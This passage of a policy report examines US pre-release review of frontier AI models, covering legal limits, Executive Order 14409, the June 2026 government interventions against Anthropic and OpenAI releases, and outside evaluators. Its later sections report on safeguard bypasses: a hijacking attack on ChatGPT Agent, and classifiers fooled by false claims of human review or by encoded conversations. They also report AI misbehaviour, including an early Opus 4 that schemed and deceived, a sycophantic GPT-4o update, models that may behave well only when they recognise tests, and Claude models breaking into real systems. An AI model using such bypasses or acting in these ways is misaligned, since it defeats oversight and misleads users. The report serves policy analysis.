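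The courts haven't settled whether a model is speech. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his work. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

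A law that blocks a model because it can break into computer networks looks more like the DVD case. The government would be regulating what the model can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses. A model's parameters are also billions of numbers that nobody reads as a message, though people use models to write and receive information. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Other courts may disagree.

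The argument for a veto is weaker when the risk comes from what a model says to people, as with harmful manipulation and influence operations, which are both on ARI's list of risks. A regulator that blocked a model for being too persuasive about politics would come much closer to censorship than one that blocked a hacking tool.

Even if releasing a model is speech, prior approval isn't always unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set conditions for licensing films. The censor must act within a short, fixed time, go to court to stop a film, and prove the case there, and the court must decide quickly. ARI's 72-hour limit on emergency orders resembles these conditions. A licensing law that let a regulator delay a model indefinitely would be far more open to challenge.

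Advisory bodies can also violate the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors letters listing publications it found objectionable. The commission had no power to ban anything, but it mentioned possible prosecution in the letters, and police officers visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. The Court held that this was unconstitutional informal censorship. By the same reasoning, an AI company might have a case if a government reviewer hinted at lost contracts or investigations when giving advice.

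A duty to publish a reply could also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to report whether a model passed a security test would probably be easier to defend, because that information is more factual and less political.

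### The designs compared

Of the fourteen designs in the table, only OpenAI's deliberately makes submission mandatory and the outcome purely advisory. No law in the table does both. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill arguably does, since it sets no pass mark, but its testing programme is a step towards permanent rules.

Of the other bills, the original FRONTIER Act is the closest to advisory review, because its verifiers recommend corrections and the government's veto is reserved for emergencies. The outcome of the American review under Executive Order 14409 is formally advisory, but submission is voluntary.

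| Design | Must the developer submit? | What do reviewers examine? | What can follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie registry, 2023 | Yes, by registering | No review required | The government gains information |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023–2025 | Yes, by reporting | No review required | No power to stop a run over bad results |
| Senate framework, 2024 | Yes | Finished model, after notice of training | Licence or refusal |
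| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Yes | Advanced AI systems | Ban for refusing to take part, but no pass mark |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by notifying | Model's risks and the developer's compliance | Panel advises the Commission, which can order changes or withdrawal |
| Illinois S.B. 315, audits from 2028 | Yes | Compliance with the law's duties | Evidence of any breach, but no approval before release |
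| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | No | Certain models before release | Advice, on paper |
| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | Yes | Model and safeguards before public release | Published advice and reply |
| Anthropic's plan, June 2026 | Yes | Model | Government can block or reverse deployment |
| ARI's plan | Yes | Models and company practices, including internal use | Binding standards and emergency halts |
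| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, for very large developers | Safety framework, governance and efforts to reduce risk | Recommended corrections, and suspension in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Yes | Advanced AI, through private verifiers | Government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Yes | Models before internal or external deployment | Binding standards, blocked releases and limits on pace |
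| MONITOR Act | Yes | Models before release, through private verifiers | Licence or refusal |

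## How has the United States' voluntary pre-release review worked?

While Congress debated its bills, President Trump set up a separate review process through Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. Within four weeks, his administration had forced two of Anthropic's models offline and asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. Neither intervention used the order's review process, which officials finished only in August and haven't published. We therefore know much more about how the government has treated developers than about how well its reviews work.

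### What the order provides

Most of the order is about defending government networks and critical infrastructure against hackers. Section 3 deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability and to design, with developers, a voluntary framework for early access. The White House text describes a process with four steps:

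1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with the classified benchmark. The NSA Director decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
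3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The terms must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

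Whether a model is covered depends on what it can do, with no threshold for compute or users, so a small model that is very good at breaking into networks could be covered while a much larger one without that skill would not be. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so the ability to help someone build a biological weapon wouldn't bring a model under review.

The process is poorly suited to models that a developer uses only internally, because the access period is timed to end when the developer shares the model with partners. If Larkfield kept a model for its own staff, the order would set no date by which the government should see it.

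The threshold is also secret, so a developer has to ask officials whether its model is covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU AI Act, whose criteria are public. Secrecy does prevent developers from training a model to score just below the threshold, because they don't know the test questions. But the government could publish which skills it tests and how much evidence the NSA Director needs, as De Mooy recommends.

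Press accounts often simplify the timing to 30 days before public release. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), for example, describes a 30-day review "before release". But the government's access can begin much earlier than that. Suppose Larkfield plans to give its model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. The government's access could begin on 30 January, three months before the public gets the model. If Larkfield planned no early release to partners, it isn't clear when the 30 days would run.

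The order also doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the government and a developer could agree to restrict a model to these partners indefinitely. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, so companies can't tell what they would have to do to become one.

The order is even vaguer about what the government does with its access. Officials may share benchmark assessments with developers "as appropriate", but they do not have to write a report or recommend anything, and developers do not have to reply.

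### What the order could require without a statute

A president can tell federal agencies what to do, but generally can't impose new duties or penalties on private companies unless Congress has granted the power to do so. Executive Order 14409 invokes no particular statute for its review. Just Security argues that courts would quickly have blocked a licensing system built on that basis. The administration therefore had little choice but to make the review voluntary, whether or not it wanted something stronger.

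Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for the development, publication, release or distribution of AI models. This only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority to demand a licence. They can still use other laws, because section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers untouched. Under section 5, the order also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a developer that suspected officials of running a secret licensing system would need some other legal ground to sue.

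Those other laws can give the government ways to pressure developers. Export-control law lets it restrict who receives sensitive technology, and De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act as another possible way to force companies to cooperate. President Biden used that act to impose the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110. The government can also decide which models its own agencies buy, so a developer that wants federal contracts may agree to a request it could lawfully refuse.

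Funding is another constraint. The order depends on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear what resources would be available for technical work such as the benchmark.

### The 90-day draft

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* says that draft was also voluntary but included a review of up to 90 days before public release. Industry representatives argued that this would delay their products. Trump called off the ceremony and told reporters, "I didn’t like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Mitchell reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

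The shorter period is a substantial concession. If a developer releases a new model every four months, a 90-day wait takes up three-quarters of the time between releases, and a 30-day wait a quarter. A developer can run a review alongside its own final tests, so it may not lose all of that time. The companies had enough influence in May to change the process before it began, so it is hard to see the order as something the government forced on them.

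### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a public version of its more restricted model Mythos 5. On 12 June, the department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone.

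Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The company said the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

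This account comes from Anthropic, which says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a reasonable precaution or a serious mistake.

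Commerce relaxed the ban in stages. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The department's AI testing centre, CAISI, stress-tested new classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) before Anthropic deployed them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that users regained access to both models the next day. Sources give the length of the shutdown as 18 or 19 days, depending on whether they count to 30 June or 1 July.

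In the letter, which Fortune quotes, Lutnick said that Anthropic's work with the government on the models' risks had produced "significant progress". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

The directive was a binding order under export-control law, not Executive Order 14409, and it applied to models already in use. It allowed Americans to keep using both models, and they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A company that verified its users' nationality could probably have kept serving Americans, though it would still have lost its foreign customers and the work of many of its staff. Export control is therefore a clumsy way to deal with a model that is dangerous whatever its user's nationality.

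### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI launched a limited preview of GPT-5.6 instead of the general release it had planned for that day. OpenAI said the government had requested this and that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to reach a general release as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

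There is no public sign that officials used a legal power to make OpenAI comply. The episode resembles the last two steps of the order's process, in which the government gets early access and then selected partners do, but the framework was still weeks from completion. De Mooy says about 100 organisations had received access, with no published criteria for choosing them. The public doesn't know whether officials were counting the government's 30 days, when those days began, or what would have happened if they had run out.

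The table separates the order's own process from what happened in June.

| | Process under Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government used | Invitation to developers | Export-control directive | Request to the company |
| When it applied | Before release to trusted partners | After release | At launch |
| Could the developer lawfully refuse? | Yes | No | Apparently yes |
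| How long it lasted | Up to 30 days | 18 or 19 days | 12 days from preview to reported clearance |

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials briefed a handful of companies and told them that the White House would not publish the framework. Semafor reports that this worried people in the industry, because companies that weren't at the briefing might not submit their models to a process they knew little about.

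Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can voluntarily submit closed models, whose parameters they keep to themselves, for officials to review under agreed security terms. The framework doesn't restrict open models, which anyone can download, once developers have released them. This is reasonable, since people may already have downloaded a model by the time it is recalled. But that makes review before release especially important for open models, and the framework seems to be aimed at closed ones.

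The voluntary review also does little about foreign developers. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't care about. Leading Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 are open, so American customers can use them without review under the order. The administration has considered separate restrictions on Chinese models.

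The Congressional Research Service warned in July that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might cover too few models, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. Nobody outside the process can check whether the final framework avoids these problems. The Service also warned that a government collection of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and there was no sign of publication by early December. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

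The results are secret too. De Mooy notes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The government has not disclosed how many models it has reviewed since August, how long the reviews took, or what it asked developers to change. It may have found serious flaws that companies quietly fixed, or it may have found very little.

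De Mooy proposes several ways to make the process accountable without revealing how the tests work. The government would publish yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews. It would have to give written reasons for any restriction, and a developer could appeal to another authority. If the review period ran out, the developer could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Larkfield would then know how long a review could delay its launch, and officials who wanted more time would have to defend the delay openly.

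### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the voluntary review is in effect a licensing system. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do, because the administration sets secret standards for models, decides who gets them early and decides when the public does. The administration disclaimed licensing on 2 June, yet took Anthropic's models offline on 12 June and restricted OpenAI's on 26 June. Conner sees the shutdown as an implicit threat to every developer that later receives a request.

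Some critics thought the order amounted to licensing before any of this happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called it mandatory licensing in all but name as soon as Trump signed it, though he thought 30 days was better than 90. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls making a similar prediction and treats the June interventions as proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. He expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. These critics disagree about much else, so the claim isn't just partisan.

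Conner worries most about abuse. He imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or blocking one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. But when the administration shut down Anthropic's models, it was already in a legal fight with the company over the Defense Department's attempt to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Conner accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with disclosure and a right to go to court.

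The government describes its policy very differently. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry" in a statement quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins also reads the framework as expressly voluntary. On this view, the government asks for early access, companies usually agree, and export controls are a separate matter of national security.

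The text supports the government's position, but it can't settle whether the review amounts to de facto licensing, because that depends on what happens in practice. The better test is whether a leading developer could refuse to submit a model, or ignore what officials told it afterwards.

No developer is publicly known to have refused review, so there is little evidence about what happens to one that does. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the public record doesn't show that officials punished it for avoiding review. If anything, it shows that cooperation didn't protect the company. A licence normally gives its holder some assurance that the product can stay on sale. Anthropic had no such assurance, and in that respect it was worse off than it would have been under an ordinary licensing law.

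The evidence about ignoring officials' wishes is stronger. OpenAI delayed a public launch it was ready to make, and Altman made clear he would have preferred not to delay it. Conner thinks OpenAI had learned from what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but OpenAI might also have agreed because it wanted government contracts or took the security concerns seriously.

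A developer might comply even without an explicit threat if it expects refusal to cost more than compliance. Suppose a new model would earn Larkfield $20 million a day, and officials ask for a limited release that delays this income by 12 days, at a cost of $240 million. Larkfield fears that if it refuses, the government might shut the model down for 90 days, at a cost of $1.8 billion. It would expect to save money by agreeing if it thinks refusal would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than about 13 percentage points. After June 2026, a cautious company might well have estimated a larger increase than that.

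Officials' wording is weaker evidence that voluntary review works like licensing. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox, a secure email company that covered the episode. But Anthropic did need the department's approval by then, because it was under a binding order. The phrase "green light", used about GPT-5.6, came from Axios, not from an official.

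Companies may also take part because they expect to benefit. Altman endorsed the order when Trump signed it. Just Security argues that leading developers gain influence over the rules and can present themselves as trusted partners of the state, while smaller competitors have to catch up. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies early to be well placed for trusted-partner status. Anthropic, whose plan would let the government block releases, wants a transparent process set out in a statute.

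Another explanation for the early access, given in a Semafor commentary, is that the 30 days mainly give the government a head start on new capabilities, including new ways to attack and defend computer networks. The commentary argues that the government doesn't yet have a method of certifying models as safe, so critics are wrong to think it is hiding one. The order supports this reading, since it also directs agencies to help hospitals, banks and utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a national security memorandum that called for making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff.

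If the head start is the main purpose, officials have less reason to block a release, and the arrangement looks less like licensing. It also looks less like a safety review, because an agency that discovers a useful new hacking method may prefer to keep it secret, whereas a safety reviewer would tell the developer to fix the model.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes a position between the two camps. It reads section 3(c) as a firm rejection of an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration, but argues that the benchmark is the kind of foundation a mandatory system would need. A later Congress could make the benchmark compulsory without inventing it. This would be harder to do well if the benchmark stayed classified, because developers would need to know what the law required.

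On balance, "de facto licensing" is a fair description of how the government treated the most advanced closed models in June 2026. One leading company needed the government's permission to restore a product, and another waited for its agreement before a full launch. But the phrase suggests more order than there was. Licensing laws usually have published criteria, deadlines and appeals, and the two companies had none of these. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter wrote that month of a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions, which is probably closer to what happened. It is much less certain that a licensing system has existed since August. No public evidence shows that the government has used the finished framework to hold back a model, and the developers of open models seem to be largely outside it.

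### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and an independent board committee reviews the results.

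The Accord covers the companies' own controls, whereas the review under Executive Order 14409 gives the government early access to particular models. The auditor works for the company and doesn't decide whether it can release a model. The board committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes any problems, so a finding could bind the company's managers even though it isn't legally binding on the company. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that there is no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

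Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will implement their internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees "will aim" to hold a first compliance review by the same date.

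## Do AI developers act on advice they are free to ignore?

Since 2024, AI developers have often acted on the findings of outside reviewers who had no power to stop a model, usually by repairing a flaw within days or weeks. There is much less evidence that a developer will accept a long delay on advice alone. In most published cases, the main evidence of improvement comes from the developer itself. The auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House Accord will also have no power to stop a model.

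### Repairs after government tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, announced the first US testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. It planned from the start to suggest safety improvements to both. CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that it can see what a model can do when safeguards don't make it refuse.

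One of the best-documented repairs followed a test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product, later attacked the released version, and found two security flaws. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a hijacking attack, which takes control of an AI agent by feeding it hostile instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

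The British tests lasted longer, from May to August 2025. UK AISI tried to get past the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the models with some restrictions removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by retraining its classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. Near the end, the testers needed sophisticated methods to find an attack that worked universally, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user.

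Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says testers could bypass an early version by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content. Anthropic patched that flaw. The testers also found a way to encode harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them, and Anthropic responded by rebuilding the architecture of its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. The redesign is better evidence than the patch that advice matters, because it takes far more work.

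Both governments have endorsed these accounts. NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", and UK AISI welcomed the companies' openness, but each referred readers to the companies' own posts for details. NIST's 2026 announcement gives no count of the recommendations CAISI has made or developers have declined. The companies chose which fixes to describe, and they had an incentive to choose ones that made them look responsive.

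### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's written arguments for the safety of its models. In the first, a trial called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

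A second review, of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, shows in more detail how a developer responds to criticism. Anthropic sent METR the unredacted report on 11 February 2026, including five passages that it withheld from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR returned a draft review on 25 February. Six days later Anthropic sent back a revised report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the objections that METR then dropped, including two significant ones. Anthropic had argued as if dangerous goals would arise mainly through reinforcement learning, when METR thought other stages of training could produce them too. METR had also asked for clearer, ideally testable, claims about the skills a model would need for sabotage.

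All of this changed the report but not the model. Opus 4.6 had already been on public sale for weeks, and METR counted the absence of major incidents as evidence that the risk was low. If the review had found a serious danger, Anthropic would have had to withdraw a product that customers were using.

METR also made recommendations that would take more work than a rewrite. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered about 10% of its staff's use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and METR wanted the figure closer to 100%. It also wanted Anthropic to investigate whether the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. Such advice is a harder test of a developer's willingness to listen, but the review ended before anyone could see whether Anthropic had followed it.

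The next review was more critical. Anthropic had argued, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point where it could fully automate research and development in key fields. Anthropic had asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Five people first gave answers suggesting that it could or probably could. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. During the review, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

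METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also objects to the choice of answers. The lowest was "Unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so the results would not have distinguished an employee who put the chance at 45% from one who put it at 0.1%. METR judged the evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer and recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording.

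METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes METR's view of the first section as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk was low. Anthropic has therefore often accepted criticism of its reasoning. We can't tell from these reviews what it would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

### Advice that developers declined

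The clearest count of accepted and rejected advice comes from the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which OpenAI made available for anyone to download in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the larger model could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. This mattered more than usual because, as OpenAI acknowledges in its model card, it can't add safeguards to such a model or withdraw it after release.

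METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for these experiments and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and explained to METR why it declined the others. This amounts to a comply-or-explain process, though no law required it. Some of METR's advice concerned a biology test called ProtocolQA. Of four such tests, it was the only one on which an earlier model, o3, had not beaten human experts. A higher score on ProtocolQA could have helped move a model over OpenAI's "High" capability threshold.

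The 53% acceptance rate counts a small clarification the same as a new experiment. It would be the same whether the nine recommendations OpenAI accepted were the easiest to carry out or the most important.

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against deploying it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. In the system card, the safety document published with the finished model that May, Anthropic reported that by its own assessment further training had largely fixed the problem. Developers routinely replace early versions, so it's hard to tell how much Apollo's advice changed Anthropic's plans.

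In April 2025, OpenAI overruled some of its own testers, who thought an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because it had done well in formal tests and with trial users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and later admitted that launching it had been the wrong decision. The testers' worry was easy to set aside because they had no measurement to support it. OpenAI lost little by reversing the decision, since it could restore the old version.

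### Advisers inside the company

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and, if the model crosses a threshold, on its safeguards. The group then advises OpenAI's leadership. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides whether to deploy the model, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group can see far more than an outside reviewer, but its members work for the person who may overrule them. Outsiders would need a record of the group's advice and of the final decisions to know how often leadership rejects that advice.

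Anthropic's policy gives outside review a limited role. The company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of these reports. Decisions about large advances in capability go to senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. Mowshowitz regards the policy as a plan because Anthropic can change it at any time.

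The Trust can also ask for an outside review of a risk report. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Trust had not asked for one when Anthropic published its August 2026 report. Anthropic can commission a review without being asked, but the Trust's power would matter most if managers did not want one.

Some employees have concluded that internal advice isn't enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which Robinson says the company's culture matters more than any particular rule. He was well placed to judge, but a general complaint about culture doesn't show which recommendations OpenAI rejected or why.

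### Who controls the findings

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports, but METR reworded only one minor point, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and otherwise published its criticism intact. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After a similar process for GPT-5, Sato, who works at METR, said the redactions had not changed the report's conclusions or tone.

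This is reassuring about the published reviews, but they could give too favorable a picture, because the public might never see a damning review that a developer vetoed. Anthropic did let METR say throughout that a review was under way, which was a useful protection because people would have noticed if no report had followed.

Redactions have mattered more in a recent case. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data to help it estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could present its estimates. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic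 withheld some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. These included METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't describe herself as part of the investigation, thought Anthropic had already passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". METR can say so publicly but can't make Anthropic apply the policy that way.

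Developers can also stop a review partway or refuse to start one. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for part of summer 2026. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes the stricter rules outside testers had to meet when the work resumed. The suspension was probably sensible, since the tests had become dangerous, but it also meant outsiders learned less about the models when there was more reason to worry about them.

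Reviewers depend on employees who will speak to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing the messages, but Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, future reviewers will hear less from employees, however much access their contracts give them.

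### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators much the same access to Anthropic that employees have, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could follow a model through training and ask why the company made particular decisions, whereas a pre-release tester usually sees only the resulting model.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it. Accenture may still do honest work, but it would have a lot to lose if its report damaged Anthropic.

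METR, which joined in October, takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free access to their models. Six METR employees will see roughly what Anthropic's risk team sees, apart from user data, legal material and details of the models' architecture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can request redactions only in categories set beforehand. METR had been asking for this change since its reviews in the spring.

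Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people who are free to choose where to look could still find serious problems, but the parts they never reach can't be assumed safe.

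OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The details below come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
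| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |

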